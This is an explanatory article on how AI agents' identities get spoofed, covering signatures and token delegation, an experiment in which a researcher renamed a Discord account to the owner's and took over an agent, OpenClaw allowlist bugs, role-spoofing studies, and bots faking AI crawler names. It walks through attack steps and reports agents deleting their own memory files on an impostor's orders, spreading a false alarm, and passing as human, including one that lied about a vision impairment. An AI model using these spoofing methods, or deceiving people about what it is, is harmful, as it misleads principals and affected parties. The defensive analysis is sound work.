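# Identity spoofing of AI agents and the duty to tell people which system they face

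## What is an AI agent's identity, and what does it mean to spoof it?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, accounts or websites with little step-by-step human approval. Agents write emails, buy tickets, fill in forms and deal with other agents. The people at the other end usually see only a name, an address or a notice, and have to work out from it who is acting and for whom. An identity claim is any statement like these, and spoofing means presenting a false one so that another party accepts it as true.

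Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses autonomous decisions and limited human supervision. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, describes an agent's components as planning, memory and tool use. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a trip to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A language model alone can write a travel plan, but an agent can also check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel, perhaps by dealing directly with the hotel's own agent.

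Suppose a hotel receives an email from "Anna's booking agent" asking it to add a night to Anna's reservation and charge the card on file. A footer reads, "An AI assistant running on Model X wrote this message."

Anna is the principal, the person the agent acts for. Under EU law, the provider is the company that developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the agent under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Anna is therefore not a deployer when she uses the agent for a holiday, but her employer would be one if it used the agent to arrange business trips. The hotel and the guest who wanted the room for that extra night are affected parties, because the agent's action affects their interests although they never chose to use it.

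### Four claims in one email

NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines an identity as the attributes that single out one subject in a given context. A subject can be software or a service, though the guidelines themselves deal only with natural persons. An agent's relevant attributes come from several places, and the email to the hotel contains four separate claims about them.

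One claim is that the sender is an AI. This would be false if a person had typed the message, perhaps a fraudster who expects the hotel's staff to blame odd phrasing on automation. It is easier to imagine the opposite case, in which the agent signs as "Anna" and the clerk believes that a guest is writing.

The name also identifies the sender as the agent that made the reservation last week, which is false if the sender is somebody else who picked the same name. What makes an agent "the same" is less obvious than it is for a person, since Anna can change the agent's instructions overnight and the provider can update its software. The useful questions for the hotel are whether this is the sender it dealt with before and whether the same party is still responsible for it.

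The claim to act for Anna can be false even when the agent is genuine. The agent may be working for somebody else. Anna may have cancelled the service a month ago. Or she may have allowed the agent to look for rooms but never to spend money, in which case it acts for her in general but has no authority to make this purchase.

The last part of an agent's identity is the model it runs on. The footer is false if the operator has quietly replaced Model X with a cheaper model. The hotel may not care, but Anna might if she picked the service because of that model, and so might anyone who later has to find out why the agent booked the wrong week.

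The hotel learns very little about the other claims by confirming one of them. For example, a message can come from an AI that runs the stated model but has no connection to Anna.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar division from an engineering perspective. It separates the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration of instructions, persona and tools), the workload (the process currently running on a machine) and the delegated identity (what a person or organisation has authorised the system to do). It has no level for the fact that the sender is an AI, probably because it deals with infrastructure in which everybody already knows that the caller is software. Its workload level divides "this agent" more finely than the hotel needs, since one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. The paper also points out that a model card, the published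 description of a model's training data and test results, does not prove that the model in service is the one the card describes.

Otsuka and colleagues also argue that identity systems built for humans cannot be extended to agents, and that engineers must start from first principles. Their reasons are that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, that anyone with the weights can copy them and run many instances, and that agents by default keep no memory between interactions. Booth and colleagues instead plan to apply existing identity standards to agents. For the hotel's purposes, the argument from unpredictable output is weaker than it seems, because people are unpredictable too and a valid passport is still good evidence of who they are. Copying is the harder problem, because the hotel cannot tell apart two identical agents that share a key.

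### From a name to a proof

Security engineers distinguish identification, authentication and authorisation, and the NIST concept paper lists separate questions for industry about each. Identification concerns who the sender is supposed to be. NIST defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something registered to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. A hotel clerk identifies the sender by reading the name on the email, authenticates the sender by checking that the name is true, and authorises the sender by deciding that it may spend Anna's money. The clerk can correctly establish that the message came from Anna's agent and still be wrong to charge the card.

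The evidence for an identity claim ranges from worthless to strong. A display name proves nothing because the sender can set it to anything, yet in one experiment an outsider gained control of an agent by doing little more than changing a display name.

A stable identifier is better because it belongs to one entity within a given context and never passes to another. Account numbers and booking references are stable identifiers that let the hotel find the right record. But they are rarely secret, so anyone who has seen Anna's confirmation can quote her booking reference.

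A bearer token is a piece of data that a system issues and then accepts from anyone who presents it, without asking for further proof. If the hotel's booking site had issued one to Anna's agent, a thief with a copy would get the same service as the agent.

A digital signature avoids handing over the secret. Anna's agent holds a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. For a message *m* it computes a signature:

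*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

The hotel then runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). Unless someone has broken the scheme, the result is "valid" only if a holder of *sk* signed exactly that message, so changing a single date would make the check fail.

Two gaps remain. First, the signature does not protect against replay. An attacker who captures the signed request for an extra night can send it again next week, and it will verify again. Protocols prevent this by including a nonce, a value that the sender never uses twice with the same key, so that the hotel can reject the repeat. Second, the hotel needs a reason to believe that *pk* belongs to Anna's agent. A certificate provides one: a certificate authority, an organisation the hotel trusts, signs a statement that ties the key to a name. Even with both gaps closed, the hotel learns which key-holder sent the message, but not whether the key-holder is a person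 or a program, or which model composed the text.

### Who accepts the false claim

The attacks that go by the name of identity spoofing differ in who ends up deceived. ("Deceived" has to cover software that accepts a false claim as well as people who believe one.)

In the clearest case, a stranger writes to the hotel claiming to be "Anna's booking agent". This deceives the hotel, which could expose the fraud by checking the sender's key or account.

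A stranger can also write to the agent and pose as Anna. If the agent accepts the message as hers, it will send the hotel a request from the right account with a valid signature. Everything the hotel can check is genuine, even though Anna never asked for anything. The fix has to be in how Anna and her agent communicate, which the hotel doesn't control.

In a third kind of attack, the thief uses the agent's real token. Zitadel's *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a blog post from a company that sells identity software, describes this as a theft problem first and an identity problem second. No identity check would have caught the attack, because the credential is genuine, and the logs show every action as the agent's.

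Swapping the model is different because the culprit may well be a business in the supply chain, such as the provider or a reseller. The agent keeps its name, account and principal, and only the claim about its model becomes false. This misleads Anna and anyone else who relied on that claim.

Finally, the agent may pass as a human, sometimes because a principal told it to. It may also lie to complete its task. OWASP lists a case in which an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

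Prompt injection is closely related to these attacks. An attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. If hidden text makes Anna's agent book the most expensive suite, the agent's identity is still intact and all four claims in its email may be true. The attack involves spoofing only if the attacker presents the hidden text as coming from Anna or another party the agent trusts.

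### What the industry lists mean by "spoofing"

OWASP covers the subject in one of its seventeen entries, T9, "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation". The entry includes attackers who "impersonate AI agents or users to perform unauthorized actions under false identities", as well as the theft of an agent's long-term credentials. The taxonomy in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) uses two narrower labels. It defines identity obfuscation as manipulating how an agent's or user's identity appears in order to evade detection, tracking or access controls. It defines trusted agent spoofing as masquerading as a legitimate agent or service so that others trust the impostor's instructions or outputs.

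| Attack | Who accepts the false claim | Place in OWASP's list | Place in the scheme of Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger poses as the agent | The hotel | Identity spoofing (T9); also rogue agents (T13) | Trusted agent spoofing |
| A stranger poses as Anna to her agent | The agent | Identity spoofing (T9) | Identity obfuscation, which includes false claims in prompts |
| A thief uses the agent's real token | The hotel's booking system | Identity spoofing (T9) | Token theft and credential theft, each under a different objective |
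| Someone swaps the model | Anna, and others who rely on the footer | No entry; supply chain compromise (T17) is nearest | No entry; supply chain compromise is nearest |
| The agent passes as a human | The clerk | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) | No entry by that name |

Of these labels, T9 covers the widest mix of threats. OWASP illustrates it with six scenarios. In "User Impersonation", an attacker plants hidden instructions that make an email agent send malicious messages in its user's name, which is prompt injection. In "Agent Identity Spoofing", an attacker compromises an HR onboarding agent and uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts. This is a takeover of a real agent, and nobody presents a false name. In "Behavioral Mimicry", a rogue agent gains access by copying how a trusted agent behaves, which is spoofing in the ordinary sense. The other three scenarios involve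 an agent that changes its identity from platform to platform, a person who acts under another user's identity to incriminate that user, and an attacker who finds a long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage.

The grouping is reasonable for developers looking for weak points around a login system, but it causes trouble when someone uses the label to choose a defence or count incidents. Signed messages would expose the mimic, but the injected email agent would sign its malicious messages just as it signs its honest ones. Revoking a stolen token ends the takeover but doesn't stop an impostor who never had a token.

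The Cisco scheme separates theft from pretence more cleanly. In its example of trusted agent spoofing, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool, with higher priority, so agents that call the name reach the attacker's version. Identity obfuscation is a looser category. It includes false claims, such as altered metadata that gives an agent an administrator's identity, but also anonymous operation and frequent changes of identity. Anonymous operation calls for a different rule from false claims, because an anonymous agent doesn't lie about its identity but gives the other side no claim to check.

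OWASP has also published a separate top ten for agentic applications, which groups these threats differently again. Auth0, another vendor of identity software, summarises the list as placing spoofing between agents under "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" and the manipulation of users who trust an agent under "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation".

### Acting as Anna, or acting for Anna

"Impersonation" has a second meaning that involves no attack. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one access token for another, uses the word for a legitimate arrangement in which A receives a token that identifies only B. Within the limits of that token, a system that receives it cannot distinguish A from B. The standard contrasts this with delegation, where A keeps its own identity and openly acts as B's representative.

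The difference is visible in the token. Under impersonation, the booking site would receive a token with Anna as its subject and nothing else about who is acting. Under delegation the token can carry an additional "act" (actor) field:

```
{
  "sub": "anna@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent@example.net" }
}
```

The site can now record that the agent added the night on Anna's authority, and it can let agents change dates but not charge cards. If Anna's agent passes the job to a specialist hotel agent, the standard allows one actor field inside another, with the current actor outermost. The receiving system may read the earlier actors for information but must not use them to decide on access.

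Many agents run on the impersonation pattern without anyone having decided that they should. An employee pastes a personal access token into an agent's settings because that is the quickest way to get it working, and the logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's, as Zitadel points out. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent holders of an identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give software access to a service. The employee has authorised all this and nobody has stolen anything, but a hotel receiving a booking from the agent would still believe that a person was making it. This matters wherever the law entitles people to know that they are dealing with an AI.

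Delegation fixes this only when the two sides already share an issuer. Jones and colleagues make it optional for each authorisation server, the system that issues the tokens, to name both parties, and they set no requirements for who should trust whom. The hotel in the example has no reason to accept a token from a server it doesn't know. Booth and colleagues exclude this situation from their first phase, which covers agents inside enterprises but not "external agents from untrusted sources". In November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still inviting comments on the page for its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

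## How did a changed display name give an outsider control of an agent?

In February 2026, a researcher took control of someone else's AI agent by changing the display name on a chat account to the name of the agent's owner. The study defines an owner as the person who sets up an agent and keeps administrative control of it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which twenty AI researchers talked to six agents over two weeks and tried to break them.

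The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine that ran around the clock. The agents could run shell commands (typed commands that control a computer), in some cases with administrator rights, and the team did not restrict their tools. People reached the agents by email and on Discord, a chat platform. Four agents, including the one in this case, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

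OpenClaw keeps an agent's character, operating instructions, user profile and long-term memory in text files that the agent can edit, and feeds several of them to the model on every turn. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), a page on the study's website, counts 71 changes to the long-term memory files by three of the agents over 22 days, among 707 edits to text files of all kinds, including research essays and daily logs. An agent could therefore rewrite the files that recorded who it was and whom it served for anyone it took to be its owner.

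### From one channel to another

Case Study 8 involved an agent named Ash and its owner, Chris. Every Discord account has a permanent user ID and a display name that the account holder can change.

The attacker first asked Ash repeatedly for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to continue and said that such matters should go to Chris. The attacker then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

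Next, still using the name "Chris", the attacker opened a new private channel with Ash. The channel had no history, so Ash could not see its earlier refusals or the reasons for them. Ash mistook the attacker for its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages, and did not check further.

Ash followed the attacker's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. The attacker also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access. Reassigning access needed no password, because it was done by adding new instructions to the text that Ash worked from. Chris, who had deployed Ash, still controlled the virtual machine, but the agent running on it now took instructions from the attacker.

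Nobody forged Ash's own identity. Anyone who wrote to Ash afterwards reached the same agent account as before, under a different controller. In Case Study 11, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Chris by the same method and told Ash about an invented emergency in which a man called "Haman Harasha" was threatening Chris and all Jews. The researcher asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and other people, and within minutes recipients were asking about the message. Ash would also have posted the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

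Those recipients could have checked the sender's address and found it genuine. A footer reading "Ash, an AI agent" would also have been true, which matters for laws that rely on such notices.

### Why the name was enough

In the original channel, Ash detected the attacker because messages from one user ID appeared under two different names. Such a mismatch can reveal that somebody has changed their name, but it doesn't establish which ID belongs to Chris. In the new channel, Ash saw only one name and one ID, and had nothing to compare them with.

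Ash's suspicion did not carry over from the conversation where it arose. OpenClaw's memory files do carry over between conversations, so a warning saved in one of them might have reached the new channel.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with and what it owes to each. OpenClaw's instructions name an owner but give the model no way to verify that a message comes from that person. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

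Two other cases help show how much the owner's name mattered. In one, a researcher spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave the Discord server, and Ash agreed to go. The real Chris then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, and the agent immediately decided to stay. But people who never claimed to be the owner also got a lot from the agents, including a list of 124 email records. An outsider needed the false name only for requests the agents would otherwise have refused.

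### Storing the owner's ID

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID, as well as the display name, into the agent's instructions. In the private channel, Ash could then have compared the sender's ID with the one in its instructions and seen that they differed.

A Discord ID works only on Discord, so an agent can't use it to check whether an email or a Telegram message comes from Chris. The owner would have to register a separate identifier for each service, and some services may not offer a stable one. The agent would be as easy to fool as it is on whichever service identifies people least reliably.

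An ID also identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may be using. In Case Study 15, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked the claim by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was still using it. A thief in control of that account would have said yes. The agents also rejected every other form of proof the sender offered, so an owner who had really lost the account would have had no way to regain access to them.

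Finally, the ID has to reach the model through a channel the sender cannot write to. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on agents that don't meet this condition. The attacker sends an ordinary message that includes a copy of the markings a tool uses to separate records, and the agent reads the forged record as a real one. The method misled the ChatGPT and Claude assistants about who had sent an email. On Slack, a workplace chat service, it made an agent attribute the attacker's post to an administrator. The Slack tool in that test put each sender's name and ID in plain text above the message, so a forger could copy the ID as easily as the name.

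### How much one case proves

Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, so one successful attack was enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not try to estimate how often the attack would work. Several researchers tried and failed to spoof the owner before one succeeded. The team didn't record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

Case Study 8 also covers only one agent on one model, and does not compare it with the two Claude agents. The software was immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through the study. The account is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary lists a system shutdown among the requests Ash carried out, but a screenshot caption describes Ash as only beginning to prepare for one. Another caption describes Ash modifying its files, while the text describes it deleting them. The Agents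 of Chaos website has a *Suggestions* page for proposed corrections, each with evidence from the Discord or OpenClaw logs.

OpenClaw's developers could object that they tell people to avoid this set-up. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* covers a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and rules out sharing an agent among adversarial users. Under this policy, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Twenty people told to break the agents were clearly outside those limits. But the policy makes the owner responsible for keeping every untrustworthy person away from a product whose selling point is that it answers messages. People who join a shared Discord server are also unlikely to have read the policy.

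### The same mistake in ordinary code

OpenClaw's own code made a similar error many times, with no language model involved. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Thirteen concern the allowlist, the owner's list of accounts whose messages the agent will accept. In each case, the program checked the list against a name that the sender could change.

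On Nextcloud Talk, for example, an owner might allow the user "alice". The program checked that entry against permanent IDs but also accepted a matching display name, so anyone who renamed themselves "alice" got through. Telegram usernames carried a further risk, because a user can give one up and a stranger can then claim it and the access attached to it. The developers had meant name matching as a convenience, and one of their automated tests checked that it worked for Telegram usernames.

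The developers fixed the flaws mostly by deleting the name comparison. For Telegram, they also wrote a tool that looks up the numeric ID behind each saved username, so that existing users would not lose access. Suwansathit and colleagues say the flaw recurred because OpenClaw's developers built each platform's connection separately, with no shared code for checking identity. The researchers argue that one shared function would have prevented all thirteen flaws.

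Shapira and colleagues count the spoof in Case Study 8 among the failures that stem from how language models work, since a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. They think this weakness would remain even with an authentication layer. That seems too pessimistic for this attack, because a few lines of ordinary code comparing the sender's ID with Chris's could have blocked the privileged requests even if the model misidentified the sender. The underlying weakness matters when hostile text reaches the agent through the real owner, for instance in a web page that Chris asks Ash to read.

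Discord alone needed several repairs:

- In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27484* (2026) reported that users without administrator rights could request moderation actions by faking the fields that identify a sender.
- In March, GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) described how OpenClaw simplified user names before comparing them, so that two different names could match the same allowlist entry.
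- In June came the flaw closest to Case Study 8. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), versions before 2026.5.7 could admit a Discord user whose display name matched an entry meant for someone else.

The Slack connection had the same fault, which GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) recorded in July. OpenClaw now disables name matching on Discord by default, and an owner who wants it has to turn on a setting called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching".

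Permanent IDs help only if the right ones are on the approved list. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports a flaw in how OpenClaw converts approved names into IDs when the service starts. An attacker who took an approved name shortly before a restart could get their own permanent ID onto the list. Hermes, a similar framework from Nous Research, adds the person who installs it to its list as the bot's owner during setup.

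### Being allowed in and being the owner

An allowlist determines who may talk to the agent, but the problem in Case Study 8 was identifying which of those people was the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most chat channels now answer an unknown direct-message sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. That would delay a stranger, but the researchers in the study were meant to be able to talk to Ash.

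OpenClaw's code has at times confused permission to message an agent with ownership of it. Under OpenClaw's *fix* for its Discord settings, the text given to the model treated any sender on a server's or channel's user list as the owner. If that list contained names, someone who adopted one of them could have been treated as the owner as well as allowed in. A separate revision, in OpenClaw's *Agents* code, was safer because it instructed the model not to assume that approved senders are the owner.

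*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined what information about a sender OpenClaw and three related frameworks passed to the model as of April 2026. OpenClaw checked whether the sender was the owner, but used the result only to restrict some tools to the owner. The model received the message without a stable user ID. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, inherited this behaviour. SecLawAI passed on the sender's first name from Telegram, which anyone can change, and IronClaw kept a stable ID internally but dropped it before the text reached the model. OpenClaw's maintainers closed a report of the issue as "not planned", consistent with their policy of designing for one trusted operator.

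These findings are hard to reconcile with Ash's comparison of user IDs two months earlier. A change between versions or the way the Discord connection labelled messages might explain the difference.

### Would newer models accept the name?

Siu and colleagues also tested how well models use information about identity. They wrote 135 pairs of office tasks in which the request stayed the same and one fact changed, such as whether the user had permission or whether a verified colleague had written a document. To pass a pair, a model had to carry out the legitimate request and refuse the other. Ten models passed an average of 5.8% of the pairs without the relevant information, and 49% when given a label naming each document's author and a list of what the user was allowed to do.

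In the tasks that varied only the user's permissions, none of the ten models improved significantly when told who the verified sender was but not what that person could do. An ID in Ash's instructions would therefore have solved only part of the problem, unless the instructions also listed what only Chris could order. Even with all the information, the models failed to complete about 37% of the requests they should have carried out. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should make these checks.

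Other experiments from the second half of 2026 tested related lies rather than the display-name trick itself. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, researchers planted a false claim of authority, worded as a routine notice from an institution, in the stored memory of 45 model versions. Results varied widely, and newer releases tended to resist better than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's models did not comply in any of more than 2,400 trials under standard conditions, but the researchers got past them by blending the claim into its context.

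*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) covers attacks that disguise text from another source as a message from the user. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which it succeeded 72.5% of the time. In another, the models carried out the attacker's tasks between 63% and 104% as often as when the real user requested them.

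A model may also recognise that it cannot verify who somebody is and then accept their claim anyway. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a person claims to have developed the model, which correctly replies that it cannot check this. The person then asks it to devise a test, and the model writes the questions, marks the answers and declares the person verified.

Ash had made much the same mistake in Case Study 1, when it double-checked a destructive request by asking the person who had made it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites that case and the display-name attack as reasons to take approval out of the conversation. The paper's system sends each sensitive action to the owner's phone for a cryptographic signature, which an impostor in a chat channel cannot supply.

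## How do bots pose as well-known AI agents on the web?

A bot can pose as a well-known AI agent by copying that agent's user-agent string, the line of text that identifies it to websites. The sender can set this string to anything, as with the display name in Ash's case. In October 2026, attackers used a popular agent's name while trying stolen passwords on an online marketplace. Conversely, in September, a genuine agent began visiting a telecom carrier's site while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

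### What a website can see

If Anna's agent books through the hotel's website instead of by email, the site can examine the visitor's user-agent string, IP address, browser fingerprint and behaviour.

A bot can pose as a well-known AI agent by copying its user-agent string, the text that a program sends with a web request to identify itself. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's web crawler, sends a string that contains "ClaudeBot/1.0" and an Anthropic email address after some standard text that many browsers also send. Anyone can send the same string without access to Anthropic's systems, because most software for fetching web pages has a setting for it. *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers*, a report by GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet scanning, describes impostors whose string matched ClaudeBot's exactly, so a rule based only on the string could not have distinguished them from the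 real crawler.

An IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is harder to fake because the site sends the page to that address, and a visitor that gave a false one would never receive it. But attackers can rent addresses, including those of home internet connections, so an address from a home connection doesn't prove that a person is browsing.

A browser fingerprint combines technical details of the visitor's software and device. Details such as the installed fonts can identify a single device, while a fingerprint taken only from the form of the request may identify only the program that sent it. GreyNoise saw one request fingerprint appear under more than 1,500 user-agent strings in 90 days, most of them from ordinary browsers. Some fingerprints require the visitor's browser to run code sent by the site. Cequence (2026), a company that sells bot detection, points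 out that an agent that sends its requests directly, without a browser, never runs that code.

Behaviour covers which pages the visitor opens, in what order, how fast and with what result. A site can read the user-agent string and IP address on the first request, but it usually needs to watch a visitor for a while before its behaviour is informative.

### Checking the name against the address

Some AI companies publish the IP addresses that their crawlers and agents use, so when a visitor claims to be ClaudeBot, a site can check its address against Anthropic's list. GreyNoise gives ClaudeBot's range as 216.73.216.0/22, which contains 1,024 addresses, and a "ClaudeBot" from any other address is probably an impostor. The site has to use the right list for each bot. OpenAI, for example, publishes separate lists for three of its bots.

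A reverse DNS lookup serves a similar purpose, using the internet's directory of names and addresses. The site looks up the hostname for the visitor's address and checks that it falls under the company's domain. It then checks that the hostname leads back to the same address. This second step is necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any hostname to it, but only the company can make its own hostnames point to that address. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports that researchers at Radware, another security company, recommend both kinds of check.

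These checks work well against crude forgeries. GreyNoise examined traffic that came from 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August 2026 under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. None of the addresses was on the companies' lists. Over the same period, thousands of other visits under ClaudeBot's name came from Anthropic's published addresses. Blocking the impostors by network would have been much harder, because their addresses were spread across 795 blocks of 256 addresses.

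Providers' address lists need upkeep, because an outdated one makes the real crawler look like an impostor. A match also shows only whose network the visitor came from. If a thief asks a genuine agent to log in with a stolen password, the agent's address will still match.

Checking a visitor's address against a list fails altogether when the agent runs in the user's own browser. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of how the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. The shop therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer and home address. Perplexity could not list every customer's address, and such a list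 would be useless because the same customers also shop by hand from those addresses.

### Impostors in the traffic

One marketplace received 414,210 visits in a week under the name of a widely used consumer agent, according to Cequence's figures from October (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. This was credential stuffing, in which attackers try username and password pairs stolen elsewhere in case people have reused them. The errors suggest that the attackers got into few accounts, if any.

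The fake visits came to about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Because the fake visits came from an attack on a single site and the genuine ones were spread across many, the comparison doesn't show that 60% of agent traffic is fake. It is still relevant to how far a site should trust a visitor's claim to be a well-known agent.

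Credential stuffing is much older than AI agents, but agents have given attackers a better disguise. Website owners used to assume that good bots "only read, never write", as TechRadar puts it. A search engine's crawler only needs to fetch pages, so a site could refuse any crawler that tried to submit a form. An agent that books hotels has to sign in and submit forms, and a site owner who wants those bookings must allow this. Security Boulevard's *Radware* (November 2025) reported that bots were already using the names of AI agents for account takeovers and financial fraud.

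Other impostors look for secrets that website owners have left exposed. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 AI bots. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* that these included OpenAI and Claude crawlers, and that the actor's scanner searched for credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files.

Other companies have seen similar activity. *AI Bot Cosplay*, from the network company Fastly, counts over six million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files. GreyNoise found a cluster of scanners using 13 crawler names from eight companies. Many of their requests were for ".env" files, where applications keep database passwords and access keys. Under the six names that GreyNoise studied most closely, the scanners never requested robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a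 site automated visitors may read. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file and never requested a credential file.

One of the six names, "Google-Extended", was a mistake. Publishers put that word in robots.txt to opt out of AI training, and no Google crawler uses it as a user-agent string. All 263,849 sessions under that name were therefore forged, and a site could have rejected them without checking any IP addresses.

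All these companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. GreyNoise's findings are the easiest to check because it published the 824 addresses and the lists it compared them with. Pogorelec's article names neither the marketplace nor the agent in Cequence's case, so outsiders have little to test. The companies may also have seen some of the same scanners, so their totals can't be added together. GreyNoise says it observed only requests and has no evidence that any site returned a file.

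Most of this evidence concerns crawlers, which collect pages, rather than agents that act for a customer. There is less evidence that bots impersonate agents, and it comes mainly from Cequence's marketplace case and Radware's warning.

### The agent that looked like a desktop browser

In Cequence's other case, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a large telecom carrier's sites the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for a trade-in and put devices in shopping carts. They used the user-agent string of an ordinary desktop browser.

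A browser update exposed the bots. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, as people restarted their computers at different times. In the suspicious traffic, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours, as would be expected if a single operator had updated a fleet of cloud browsers.

The case shows that a successful login is weak evidence of who is acting. The account presumably belonged to the customer, who had probably supplied the authentication code or given the agent access to it. Cequence's system classified more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue while monitoring it.

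This detection method depends on central control of the browsers. If the same agent had run on its customers' own computers, their browsers would have updated at the usual uneven pace. The method also requires traffic from many sessions over several days, so the carrier could not have used it to determine whether a particular visitor was an agent.

The string may have been accurate. A cloud browser can be a real copy of a desktop browser, and the string describes only the software, not whether a person or a program is operating it. In that case the agent would have made no false statement, but the carrier would still have had good reason to think a customer was clicking.

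### What agents reveal by default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued what the developers of 30 widely used agents had disclosed as of 31 December 2025. The agents included chat assistants, browser agents and platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

| What the developers documented | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice for disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
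| Stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that a site can check | 7 |
| Strings like those of the Chrome browser, with residential or local IP addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. By contrast, the developer of Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

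Staufer and colleagues summarize the first row by saying that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default. Their method does not quite support this, because they read documentation, tried some products and wrote to the companies, but did not test how the agents behaved. An agent with no documented practice might still identify itself. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The table is also nearly a year old, and several of the agents have probably changed since.

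Even so, address checks cover a minority of agents. For the other 23, a hotel had no complete set of published strings and addresses to check a visitor against.

### Must an agent identify itself to a website?

Amazon and Perplexity have been in litigation in the US over Perplexity's Comet assistant since November 2025. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

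Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts, at their direction, without disclosing to Amazon that it was an AI agent.

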